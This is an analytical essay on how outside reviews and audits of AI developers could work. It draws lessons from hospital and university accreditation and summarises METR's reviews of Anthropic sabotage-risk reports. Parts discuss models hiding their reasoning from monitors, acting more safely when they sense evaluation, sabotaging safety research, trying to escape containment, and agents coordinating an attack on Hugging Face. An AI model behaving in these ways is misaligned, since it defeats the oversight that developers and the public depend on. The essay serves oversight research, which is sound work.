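The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. Lam and colleagues made four main comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. Only the difference in medical readmissions met this threshold. The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, so they concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality.

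That conclusion is slightly too strong. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in medical deaths ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from one fewer death per 1,000 admissions, a modest benefit, to one fewer per 125, a large one. Calling the effect small and uncertain would be fairer than saying there was none.

The two groups also differed greatly in size. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 percent of those accredited by The Joint Commission, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. Lam and colleagues expected any bias to favour accreditation, because hospitals with more money are more likely to choose it. Because both groups were inspected, the study can't show whether inspecting a hospital is better than not inspecting it.

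The Joint Commission replied that the study's method had biased the results (Becker's ASC Review, *The Joint Commission responds to study casting doubt on accreditation benefits*). Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He also cited a count of 170 published studies, of which only four were negative and 22 neutral, but such a count weighs weak and strong studies equally. Much of the earlier research also measured whether hospitals followed procedures that The Joint Commission emphasises and checks. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, examined measures of this kind, and four of the five authors worked for The Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues describe the advantage they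 found for accredited hospitals as marginal.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, found more favourable evidence on patients' health. Of 24 studies that examined clinical outcomes, 15 reported a positive effect and five reported none. The studies that found lower mortality covered only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of these studies found fewer deaths in hospitals that complied better with the standards. But a well-run hospital will probably both comply with standards and keep more patients alive, so this does not show that compliance reduced deaths.

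The choice of accreditor appears to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no consistent difference between hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of two accreditors, found a significant difference in one of 24 outcomes, about as many as chance alone would produce.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (2015) tracked hospital measures before and after an accreditation survey, or inspection. It found no significant change in mortality, and attributed this largely to standards that concern structures and processes more than results. One measure of infections rose significantly after the survey, perhaps partly because better surveillance detected more of them. If Larch's developer improves its monitoring after a review, it too may report more incidents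 the following year, and readers could mistake this for a decline in safety.

### Hospitals during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive at hospitals unannounced every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2017) examined whether patients do better while the inspectors are there. A bad result can damage a hospital's reputation or even lead to its closure, according to a passage from the study quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*.

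Barnett and colleagues used Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared about 245,000 patients admitted during inspection weeks with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after. Hospitals do not choose the date of an unannounced inspection, so the two groups should be similar, and their recorded characteristics were similar.

Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. If the inspections caused this difference, they prevented roughly 290 deaths among patients admitted in those weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. The researchers also reshuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the actual fall was larger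 than 99.5 percent of the resulting changes.

These results leave the cause open. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in *Clostridium difficile* infections, in deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital, or in two standard measures of patient safety. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the benefit did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, and that the researchers thought greater vigilance among staff might explain it. Barnett compared the staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police car, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Patients' chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*. This is plausible, but the study did not measure vigilance. The lower end of the confidence interval is also close to zero. The patients averaged about 73 years old, so the effect may be different for other people.

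If the explanation is right, being watched can make people work more safely, even in ways that nobody is checking. It would also mean that inspectors see safer work than usual. Arriving unannounced stops a hospital from preparing for a particular date, but it doesn't stop staff from behaving differently once the inspectors arrive.

Reviewers of an AI developer should expect staff to perform better than usual during a visit. Suppose the engineers who monitor Larch usually take two hours to respond to an alert, but take 20 minutes while the reviewers are at the next desk. A report based on the visit would describe a fast and careful team. The reviewers can avoid this by checking recorded response times from the months before the company knew they were coming. Models can also behave better under test, so both the staff and the system under review could look safer than they normally are.

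An embedded evaluator might keep staff vigilant for as long as she stays, or staff might get used to her and go back to their old habits. The hospital study compared single weeks with the weeks around them, so it cannot show which is more likely.

### What AI developers have in common with universities and hospitals

WSCUC replaced its 2013 standards in 2023. AI developers have no common standard. Each writes its own safety framework and may revise it several times a year, as Anthropic did in 2026. An accreditor could still write some general criteria now, such as requiring every developer to name a person who can stop a dangerous test, while letting the company decide who that is. Deciding how many attempted breaches a developer's monitors may miss would be much harder. The hospital studies are also a reason for caution, because even well-established process standards may be only weakly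 connected to the results people care about.

Qualified peers are scarce. Lam and colleagues studied 4,400 hospitals, whereas METR counted twelve developers with safety frameworks. Edinburgh's five-year rule would be very restrictive in such a small field. Anthropic's first framework is only three years old, so the rule would exclude everyone who has ever applied it as an employee. A review of Anthropic might reasonably use a shorter interval, but the reviewers would then have closer ties to the people they are judging.

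Many of the remaining experts work for competitors that could use what they learned. Universities also compete for students, but a visiting chemist is unlikely to learn anything that would help her own university attract them from the one she reviews. Reviewers from universities, public bodies and evaluation firms would avoid this problem, though they may know less about how a large developer works from day to day. Reviewers who depend on fees from developers have a different conflict of interest.

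Edinburgh keeps a School's self-assessment confidential and publishes the reviewers' report in full. An AI developer could keep its own self-assessment confidential without much difficulty, but it could not always publish the full report. A full report on Larch, for example, might explain how to get around the filters that block requests about biological weapons. The published version should leave out the method but still tell readers that the filters failed.

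AI systems also change faster than degree programmes. At Edinburgh, more than nine months pass between the meeting that sets the scope and the School's first formal response. That delay is tolerable for a degree programme that changes a little each year. At OpenAI, less than two months passed between the first sighting of the agents' improvised message board and the attack on Hugging Face. A review team that finds an urgent fault therefore has to report it at once, and the developer should have days to respond instead of 14 weeks.

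The worst harms are so rare that it is very hard to find out whether reviews work. Barnett and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.12 percentage points in mortality because they had 1.7 million admissions and about 7 percent of the patients died. Suppose that six AI developers have outside reviews and six do not, that an unreviewed developer has a serious breach once every five years on average, and that reviews halve the rate. The twelve companies would then have 1.8 breaches a year between them. Researchers would need about 68 breaches, or nearly 40 years of data, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. They could count smaller incidents instead, but those counts also depend on how hard each company looks. A single disaster could also do so much harm that reviewers should not wait for one, so developers will have to adopt or reject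 reviews on less direct evidence.

Reviewed organisations in every field may have reasons to conceal problems. A hospital could lose its Medicare payments and a college its accreditation. An AI developer may risk a delayed release, lawsuits, new regulation or a lower share price, and often much more money is at stake. A procedure that depends on the organisation's own account is less suitable where these reasons are strong, even if the particular company is honest. A signed letter from the chief executive helps only if somebody can check what it says.

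### Which features carry over

The self-study would work well for AI developers, provided that reviewers can also check evidence outside it. WSCUC's worksheet would be easy to adapt. For each promise in its safety framework, Larch's developer would have to cite the record showing that it kept the promise, and the reviewers would start with any empty rows. As in a validated self-assessment, they should also open records that the staff did not select.

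Site visits would also suit audits of AI developers, especially the private meetings. Edinburgh keeps a School's staff out of the room when reviewers talk to its students, and a developer's managers should likewise stay out of interviews with engineers. The visit should supplement records made before it, because people may behave quite differently while reviewers are present.

The written response may be the most useful feature to copy. A company can easily accept a recommendation to "improve its monitoring" and then forget it. Under Edinburgh's rules, the reviewers would have to address it to, say, the head of security, who would have to give a completion date and keep reporting until the work was done.

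Other features of university reviews would not suit AI developers. Edinburgh lets the head of a School nominate the outside reviewers, which is reasonable when the review is meant mainly to help the School, but would be a poor way to reassure the public about a company whose mistakes could hurt people who never use its products. Peer review by competitors would need much stronger protection for trade secrets than universities usually need. Above all, an accreditor should not accredit an AI developer for six to ten years, because it would be vouching for the safety of models that have not been designed yet.

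## What a periodic review can establish

A reviewer can reach conclusions of varying strength about how a developer works now. The weakest is that a safety procedure exists. A stronger one is that staff followed it in the cases she sampled, and stronger still is that decision-makers had the relevant evidence. She might go further and conclude that the procedure is adequate, or even that the remaining risk is low.

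Suppose Larch's developer has copied OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing activity after the most severe alerts. What a reviewer can conclude about this rule depends on whether she reads documents, checks records, talks to staff, watches them work or runs her own tests.

### From a written rule to low risk

Documents are enough to show that the rule exists. The reviewer can read it in the on-call manual and check an organisation chart to see who may restart a paused test. Homewood and colleagues point out that such documents are easy to collect and reveal few secrets. They could still mislead the reviewer, because the safety team may have replaced that version of the manual, or the developer may have written the rule a week before the review. Checking the document's history and asking a few engineers to describe the rule from memory would expose most such cases.

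The reviewer can check whether staff followed the rule by comparing the recorded times of alerts and pauses. She can also do a walkthrough, tracing one alert from the monitor to the final decision and noting who took each step. Her conclusion covers only the alerts she sampled, and it will be wrong if somebody has altered the records. An engineer can also classify a severe alert as minor to avoid the rule without appearing to break it, so the reviewer should look at some minor alerts too.

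Establishing that decision-makers had the relevant evidence is harder. Suppose copies of Larch tried to escape from their isolated test environment in three of 200 runs, but the summary for the chief executive reported "no significant containment problems". Neither the test results nor the summary would look suspicious alone. The reviewer has to compare them, read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and interview both the testers and the chief executive. She may learn that a tester passed on the warning in a corridor, or that it was on page 80 of an attachment nobody opened. She should also ask executives to explain the evidence in their own words, because people can receive information without understanding it, as the leaders at OpenAI did when they failed to grasp the importance of the agents' message board.

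Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers access to people more important than access to files. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor with none. That is an exaggeration, but interviews help a reviewer decide which documents to read. Interviews can also mislead. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain when the company releases a model. Their remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may disclose under their confidentiality agreements.

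A developer can follow the 30-minute rule and still react too slowly. Whether the rule is adequate depends on how much damage copies of Larch could do in half an hour, which the reviewer cannot determine from a log of past pauses. She could run a drill in which a harmless program imitates a breach, or repeat the developer's tests of how quickly Larch breaks into a practice network. She could also try to get past the monitors, since the rule only helps if they raise an alert.

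A reviewer who repeats a developer's test may also repeat its flaws. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers gave AI models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI developer. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. If Larch is more careful with people it takes for staff, the reviewer could get the same reassuring result as the developer without realising that both tests had the same flaw.

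Chiodo would therefore sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help anticipate new problems. Reviewers have good reason to use both methods, because ordinary use shows how Larch usually behaves and deliberate tests can show what it might do in situations that have not yet arisen.

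The conclusion that the remaining risk is low covers everything the developer does, so it can be false even if every finding behind it is true. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways in which it can happen:

- Auditors examine the best-behaved model and overlook a riskier one that the company uses internally.
- They test Larch with a strict filter, which the developer later loosens.
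- They find that each part of a system is safe, but the parts are dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still cause harm once it has tools and can act over many steps.
- They find that the public product is secure, but thieves can reach the model's weights and run it without the product's safeguards.

To exclude all four, auditors would have to know about every model the company has, how it uses its computing hardware, and who makes the decisions about both. A good result for Larch alone gives them much less information than that.

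### How many cases to sample

The monitors at a large developer may raise thousands of alerts a year, so a reviewer can read only some of them. Suppose that staff broke the rules in a share *p* of their decisions, and that she draws *n* decisions at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean. The probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which makes her chance of catching at least one breach:

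1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of decisions that broke the rules | Chance with 10 cases | Chance with 59 cases | Chance with 299 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

A reviewer who reads ten cases would usually miss a problem that affects one decision in twenty. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, she would need to read 59 cases, assuming the sample is a small part of a large total. In the earlier self-assessment example, where five of 100 alerts were mishandled, she would need to read 45.

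The same arithmetic applies when a review finds no violations. If staff had broken the rules in 26 percent of decisions, ten clean cases in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten clean cases therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly a quarter, and it takes fifty-nine to rule out rates above about 5 percent.

A failure rate of one in a thousand might be acceptable for paperwork, but that one failure could be an ignored alert that leads to a breach. A sample of 59 would almost certainly miss it. The reviewer should read the file on every severe alert and sample the rest at random.

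The reviewer also has to recognise the breaches she reads about. If she misses half of them, her chance of catching at least one in 59 cases falls from 95 to 78 percent, and she would need 119 cases to bring it back to 95. Adding a colleague who knows the monitoring system may therefore improve the review more than reading a few dozen extra cases.

None of these figures apply if the developer picks the sample. A manager who knows which files are clean can hand over only those, and the reviewer will find no breach however many she checks. Even an honest manager may choose tidy files because they are easier to explain. The reviewer should get the complete list of files and draw the sample herself, without announcing her choices in advance.

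The list may also be incomplete. Suppose staff mishandled 50 of 1,000 alerts, and 40 of those 50 left no record. The list then contains 960 alerts, of which staff mishandled ten, or about 1 percent. A random sample of 59 now has only a 46 percent chance of including a mishandled alert. If none of the 50 left a record, reviewers would find none of them even by reading the whole list.

Reviewers can look for unlogged events by checking records that the developer keeps for other reasons. For example, the computing bill might show that a test of Larch ran for six hours on a night for which there is no test log. Brundage and colleagues propose a systematic version of this called compute accounting, in which auditors trace how a company used its computing power and look for undeclared work. They admit that this is technically difficult and that auditors doing less intensive audits will have to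 trust the company's figures. They also suggest random sampling of logs, and protected channels and rewards for staff who report omissions. They want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

### How long a lapse can last

With yearly reviews, a lapse that begins at a random time starts six months before the next review on average, and more than nine months before it in one case out of four. Reviewing twice a year would halve these intervals, but the reviewers would still have to find the problem and report it.

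A lot can change at an AI developer in six months. If Larch's developer releases a new model every two months, it will release three during an average wait. The rules may change just as quickly. A reviewer who finished in January 2026 would not have examined any of the five versions of Anthropic's policy that took effect between then and July.

A short lapse can begin and cause harm between reviews. A brief yearly visit to OpenAI on a random date would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the breach of Hugging Face, and the reviewers would still have had to notice the board. If the records survived, a later review could reconstruct what happened and help prevent a repeat, but it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

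Reviewing everything every month would shorten the average wait for a review to about two weeks, but a thorough review can itself take months. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest matching the timing to how quickly each thing changes. Reviewers would examine matters that change slowly, such as who holds authority and how the company responds to incidents, once or twice a year. A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger an additional review, and automated monitoring would cover the settings of live systems, which can change within hours.

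They also want findings to expire. Auditors might state that a conclusion about Larch holds only for its current version, with the biological-weapons filter switched on and no internet access. If the developer changed any of these, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone checked again. This is a sensible way to keep people from trusting a new system because of an old report. But experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new check, and the auditors may depend on the developer to tell them about changes.

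Homewood and colleagues discuss how the timing of a review affects behaviour. A company that can call in reviewers whenever it likes may wait until its records look good, while a regular date encourages staff to behave well for the occasion. Tying reviews to releases partly avoids this problem, because staff would be on their best behaviour when the risk is highest. But companies are likely to resist any review that could delay a release, and problems could grow unseen when releases are far apart. Even for their most thorough option, Homewood and colleagues recommend a review every 12 months, because they doubt that more frequent ones would be worth the extra cost. A yearly review may be enough for checking who has the authority to stop a test, but the monitors themselves need to be checked more often.

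### The method for a compliance review

When Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, some developers had already promised outside compliance reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to conduct one. Their method begins with choosing a reviewer, and they rate six kinds of firm on knowledge of AI, risk management and compliance reviews, reputation, and ability to handle sensitive information. The four largest accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) score low on knowledge of AI and high on everything else. Specialist firms that evaluate AI models have almost the opposite profile, with deep knowledge of AI but no experience of compliance reviews at the time.

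That is why Homewood and colleagues would have the accounting firm hire the evaluation firm as a subcontractor. At Larch's developer, the accountants could check whether the right people had approved a release, while the specialists checked whether the tests behind that approval were any good. With two firms, though, each may assume the other has covered a difficult point. Putting one firm in charge makes this less likely, as long as that firm understands the specialists' work well enough to question it.

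The reviewers then choose their evidence. Homewood and colleagues list 24 sources, from press releases to model weights, and rate how confidential each one is. Informative sources tend to be sensitive. The researchers rate six of the seven technical sources, such as system logs and model test results, as highly confidential. Staff interviews are an attractive exception because they can show how a process works in practice and are only moderately confidential.

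The reviewers also need a way to grade what they find. They could grade each promise in the safety framework as written, which takes little work and is easy for readers to follow. But if Larch's developer has promised only to "respond promptly to safety concerns", two reviewers could examine the same alert and disagree about whether a response after two hours was prompt.

A second method turns each promise into an objective with specific controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that reduce risk. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The objective is to keep it accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and holding a meeting about it after each release. Reviewers test randomly selected controls for each objective and record whether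 the company has implemented them.

Grading against controls set before the review is more consistent, but the company or a firm it hires designs those controls and may choose ones that are easy to satisfy. For example, two people who never open the safety case could satisfy a control that requires two safety-case monitors. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the controls would achieve their objective, even though this means partly judging adequacy as well as checking compliance.

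The last method grades a process's maturity from one to five. If a company has promised to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level one means it makes few forecasts or none. At level three it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions, and at level five its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best forecasters. Companies often aim for level three. This method encourages steady improvement, but it is expensive, and Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

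The paper combines these choices into three packages. In the "minimalist" package, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and grades compliance directly against the framework's promises, and the company does not commit to delaying anything if the result is bad. The "more ambitious" package adds an evaluation firm, evidence from internal procedures and staff interviews, and a simple set of controls. The company also commits to delaying certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas. The "comprehensive" package uses all four types of evidence and a detailed set of controls.

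Homewood and colleagues believe that leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. The minimalist package would show little more than that procedures exist, so a company that publicised such a review as proof of compliance would be exaggerating. The more ambitious package could show that staff followed the rules in sampled cases, if the internal records include individual decisions. But it has a loophole, because the company could decide which of the reviewers' findings it agrees with before any delay applies.

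### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. The levels grade the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so auditors could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | Treatment of possible deception | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
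| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Auditors largely accept what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to the inner workings of key systems, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Auditors look for selective reporting but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
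| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant internal messages, authority to examine any process | Auditors can detect most concealment, but perhaps not the most sophisticated | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Auditors assume that a well-funded company may be trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

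Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose, very uncertain estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The second group could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AAL-1 as roughly the current state of outside testing, but Brundage and colleagues call it the peak of current practice. They found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. If they are right, even AAL-1, the minimum, would require many developers to give evaluators considerably more access than they did then.

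The levels differ in what the auditors could conclude. After an AAL-1 audit, they might report that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that Larch could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could say little about models the company uses only internally, so an AAL-1 audit of one of OpenAI's public products could easily have missed the agents' message board. At AAL-2, they might confirm that they had reproduced the company's tests and that staff had followed the release procedure. They could still miss a problem in a process they did not sample, or a training run the company had hidden.

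An AAL-3 audit could support a conclusion about the whole company, such as that it had carried out no undeclared training runs above an agreed size. The auditors would watch major decisions as the company made them, which would also shorten the time between a lapse and its discovery. AAL-4 is for cases in which the parties have strong reasons to distrust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues write in their summary that auditors at this level can rule out significant deception, but in their detailed description they accept that a completely new method of evasion might succeed.

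Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. The main obstacle is proving that nothing has been missed. Auditors would need to be confident that no employee had switched off a safety feature, which takes moments, or carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

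The scale would help readers compare audits, but it describes what auditors would do, not how often they would be right. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would be a useful start, although two auditors can agree and both be wrong. A harder test would be to plant faults in a developer's records and count how many an audit at each level finds.

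Some of the scale's supporters may also benefit from a growing market for audits. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes audits, and The Decoder reports that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but is not trying to become the auditor. This reduces its stake in the outcome.

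### Objections and replies

Reviewers can be a security risk because they learn where a developer's defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They argue that developers can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, limiting what each person sees and recording which files they open, and that reviews can uncover weaknesses the company would otherwise miss. The 247 incidents involved third parties of many kinds, so they are weak evidence of how often reviewers cause harm, but the concern is still a good reason to let only a few members of a mixed team see the most dangerous details.

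Another objection is that reviews turn into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite Goodhart's law, the idea that people who have to meet a target will pursue it instead of its purpose. If reviewers measure only how quickly engineers pause a test, engineers may learn to pause it at once and restart it without investigating. But if auditors can apply any standards they like, companies can look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's goals fixed, let its methods change, and have an independent body inspect the auditors. Homewood and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the developer. They want frameworks to state what the company will do under which conditions, and reviewers to point out any promise too vague to check.

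These replies are reasonable, but neither removes the problem. An inspector of auditors also needs standards, and auditors may learn to satisfy those. Reviewers can make the system harder to game by changing some of their checks each year without warning. They might measure how quickly pauses happen one year and the quality of the follow-up investigations the next.

The most worrying objection is that a favourable review could make people less careful while the danger remains. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a competitor if one agency refused to give the top rating. The agencies would have lost business by being strict, while any penalty for being lenient was years away. Many packages they had rated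 as very safe turned out not to be.

Scholl criticizes a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom, under which governments would license private verifiers and developers who used them would gain some protection from liability. A review that gives a developer no legal protection is less dangerous, because a company that causes harm can still be sued as usual. But the comparison partly applies to any review where the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, since customers and investors may still rely on the result.

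Homewood and colleagues reply that companies usually want well-regarded auditors, who have a reputation to protect. They also advise developers to choose a reviewer who sells them no other services. Scholl doubts that reputation is enough. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, lost its customers after Enron collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Homewood and colleagues would put these same firms in charge of a review. The firms' experience is valuable, but if Scholl is right, fear of ruin may not keep them strict.

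Even a strict and honest review can reassure people too much. Brundage and colleagues note that the public tends to believe a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. They propose that every report on an AI developer state its assurance level, its scope and anything the auditors left out. This should help specialists, but most people will see only a headline or a line in an advertisement. Reviewers could reduce the risk by writing the public summary themselves and putting the main limitation in its first sentence. For Larch, that sentence might read: "We checked 59 alerts from one product and did not examine the company's internal tests."

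## What outside reviews of AI developers have found so far

Outside reviewers have examined confidential evidence at several AI developers. METR completed five such reviews between October 2025 and August 2026, the last with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR does not accept payment for such work.

| Published | Developer | Duration | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Ten weeks | Is the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low? | Yes, though parts of the reasoning may be overconfident |
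| March 2026 | Anthropic | Four weeks | Is the same risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6? | Yes, but several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Nine weeks | Is a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research very unlikely? | Yes, but Anthropic's evidence does not establish it |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | One-month assessment period | Could AI agents inside the companies operate without human knowledge or permission? | Plausibly on a small scale, but not robustly |
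| August 2026 | OpenAI | Six days on site | What did its agents do in the attack on Hugging Face, and why? | About 1,200 agents shared a message board and 700 joined the attack |

### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, as practice for duties the company might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe. For example, a model helping with safety research might do deliberately poor work, or tamper with its successor's training data. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR.

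METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined three claims that supported the conclusion of Anthropic's report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable on long, complex tasks to carry out an elaborate plan, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations.

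The review officially began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft. It also supplied a draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model had not reached an autonomy threshold. The two sides discussed all this in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that had tested an early version of the model.

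METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a form of attestation. The checklist listed assumptions METR wanted to rely on, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had not held back any information that researchers would consider essential. METR could not publish the answers itself, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read them so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

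To check Anthropic's written answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview provides very little evidence. If one suitable employee in five knew of an error in the answers, a single random interview would miss it 80 percent of the time, while ten interviews would miss it 11 percent of the time. Volunteers may also be more comfortable with their employer than colleagues who do not come forward.

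METR achieved much more with follow-up questions. It asked for details on five subjects, and one answer changed the report. That answer concerned the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

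Anthropic had indicated on the checklist that training put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning is weaker if training had taught the model to leave some of that reasoning out of what it wrote.

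This is probably the best example so far of insiders and outsiders finding something together that neither had found alone. METR knew which answer its conclusion depended on, and Anthropic's staff could look for the facts. It also shows the risk of relying on attestations, because a developer less willing to investigate could have repeated its first answer. METR could not directly verify some other information, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

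METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report and answered others directly, while METR had added some new issues. METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without reasoning about them in writing, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model's behaviour in tests was genuine. Even so, it considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

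METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and to share the records with reviewers. This is good advice, since a company that barely looks for incidents can truthfully say it has found none. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them reasonable and clearly marked, and Anthropic followed METR's recommendation to summarise some of the redacted information.

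The review was not fully independent. A few METR employees had commented informally on earlier drafts, so METR was partly judging a text they may have helped to shape. METR also received the draft internal review soon after starting its own. It could have kept the two judgements separate, as Bröckerhoff and Kipnis did in Kazakhstan, by asking for the internal review later. Anthropic checked METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement but made no changes.

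### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next two reviews dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. By early 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure their limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if the company made modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

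According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three employees had at first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five again, and METR wrote in March that they had then all changed their answers to no.

For its May review, METR received the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five participants never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic believed that this person had clearly been answering a different question. According to METR's summary, the company had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. METR had repeated the error in its own earlier review and corrected it only after seeing more of the underlying evidence.

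One answer out of 16 hardly changes the result, but the survey had more serious flaws. The lowest estimate employees could choose was a chance of less than 50 percent, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at 1 percent. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and it asked in one heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see". It then followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk.

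METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without strong pressure, ticking an inconvenient box is easier than defending that choice to a colleague who asks about it. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and a question that lets people give any percentage. A reviewer who saw only the reported result would have had no reason to suggest these changes.

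METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, though it says that in practice it would have asked for much more information first.

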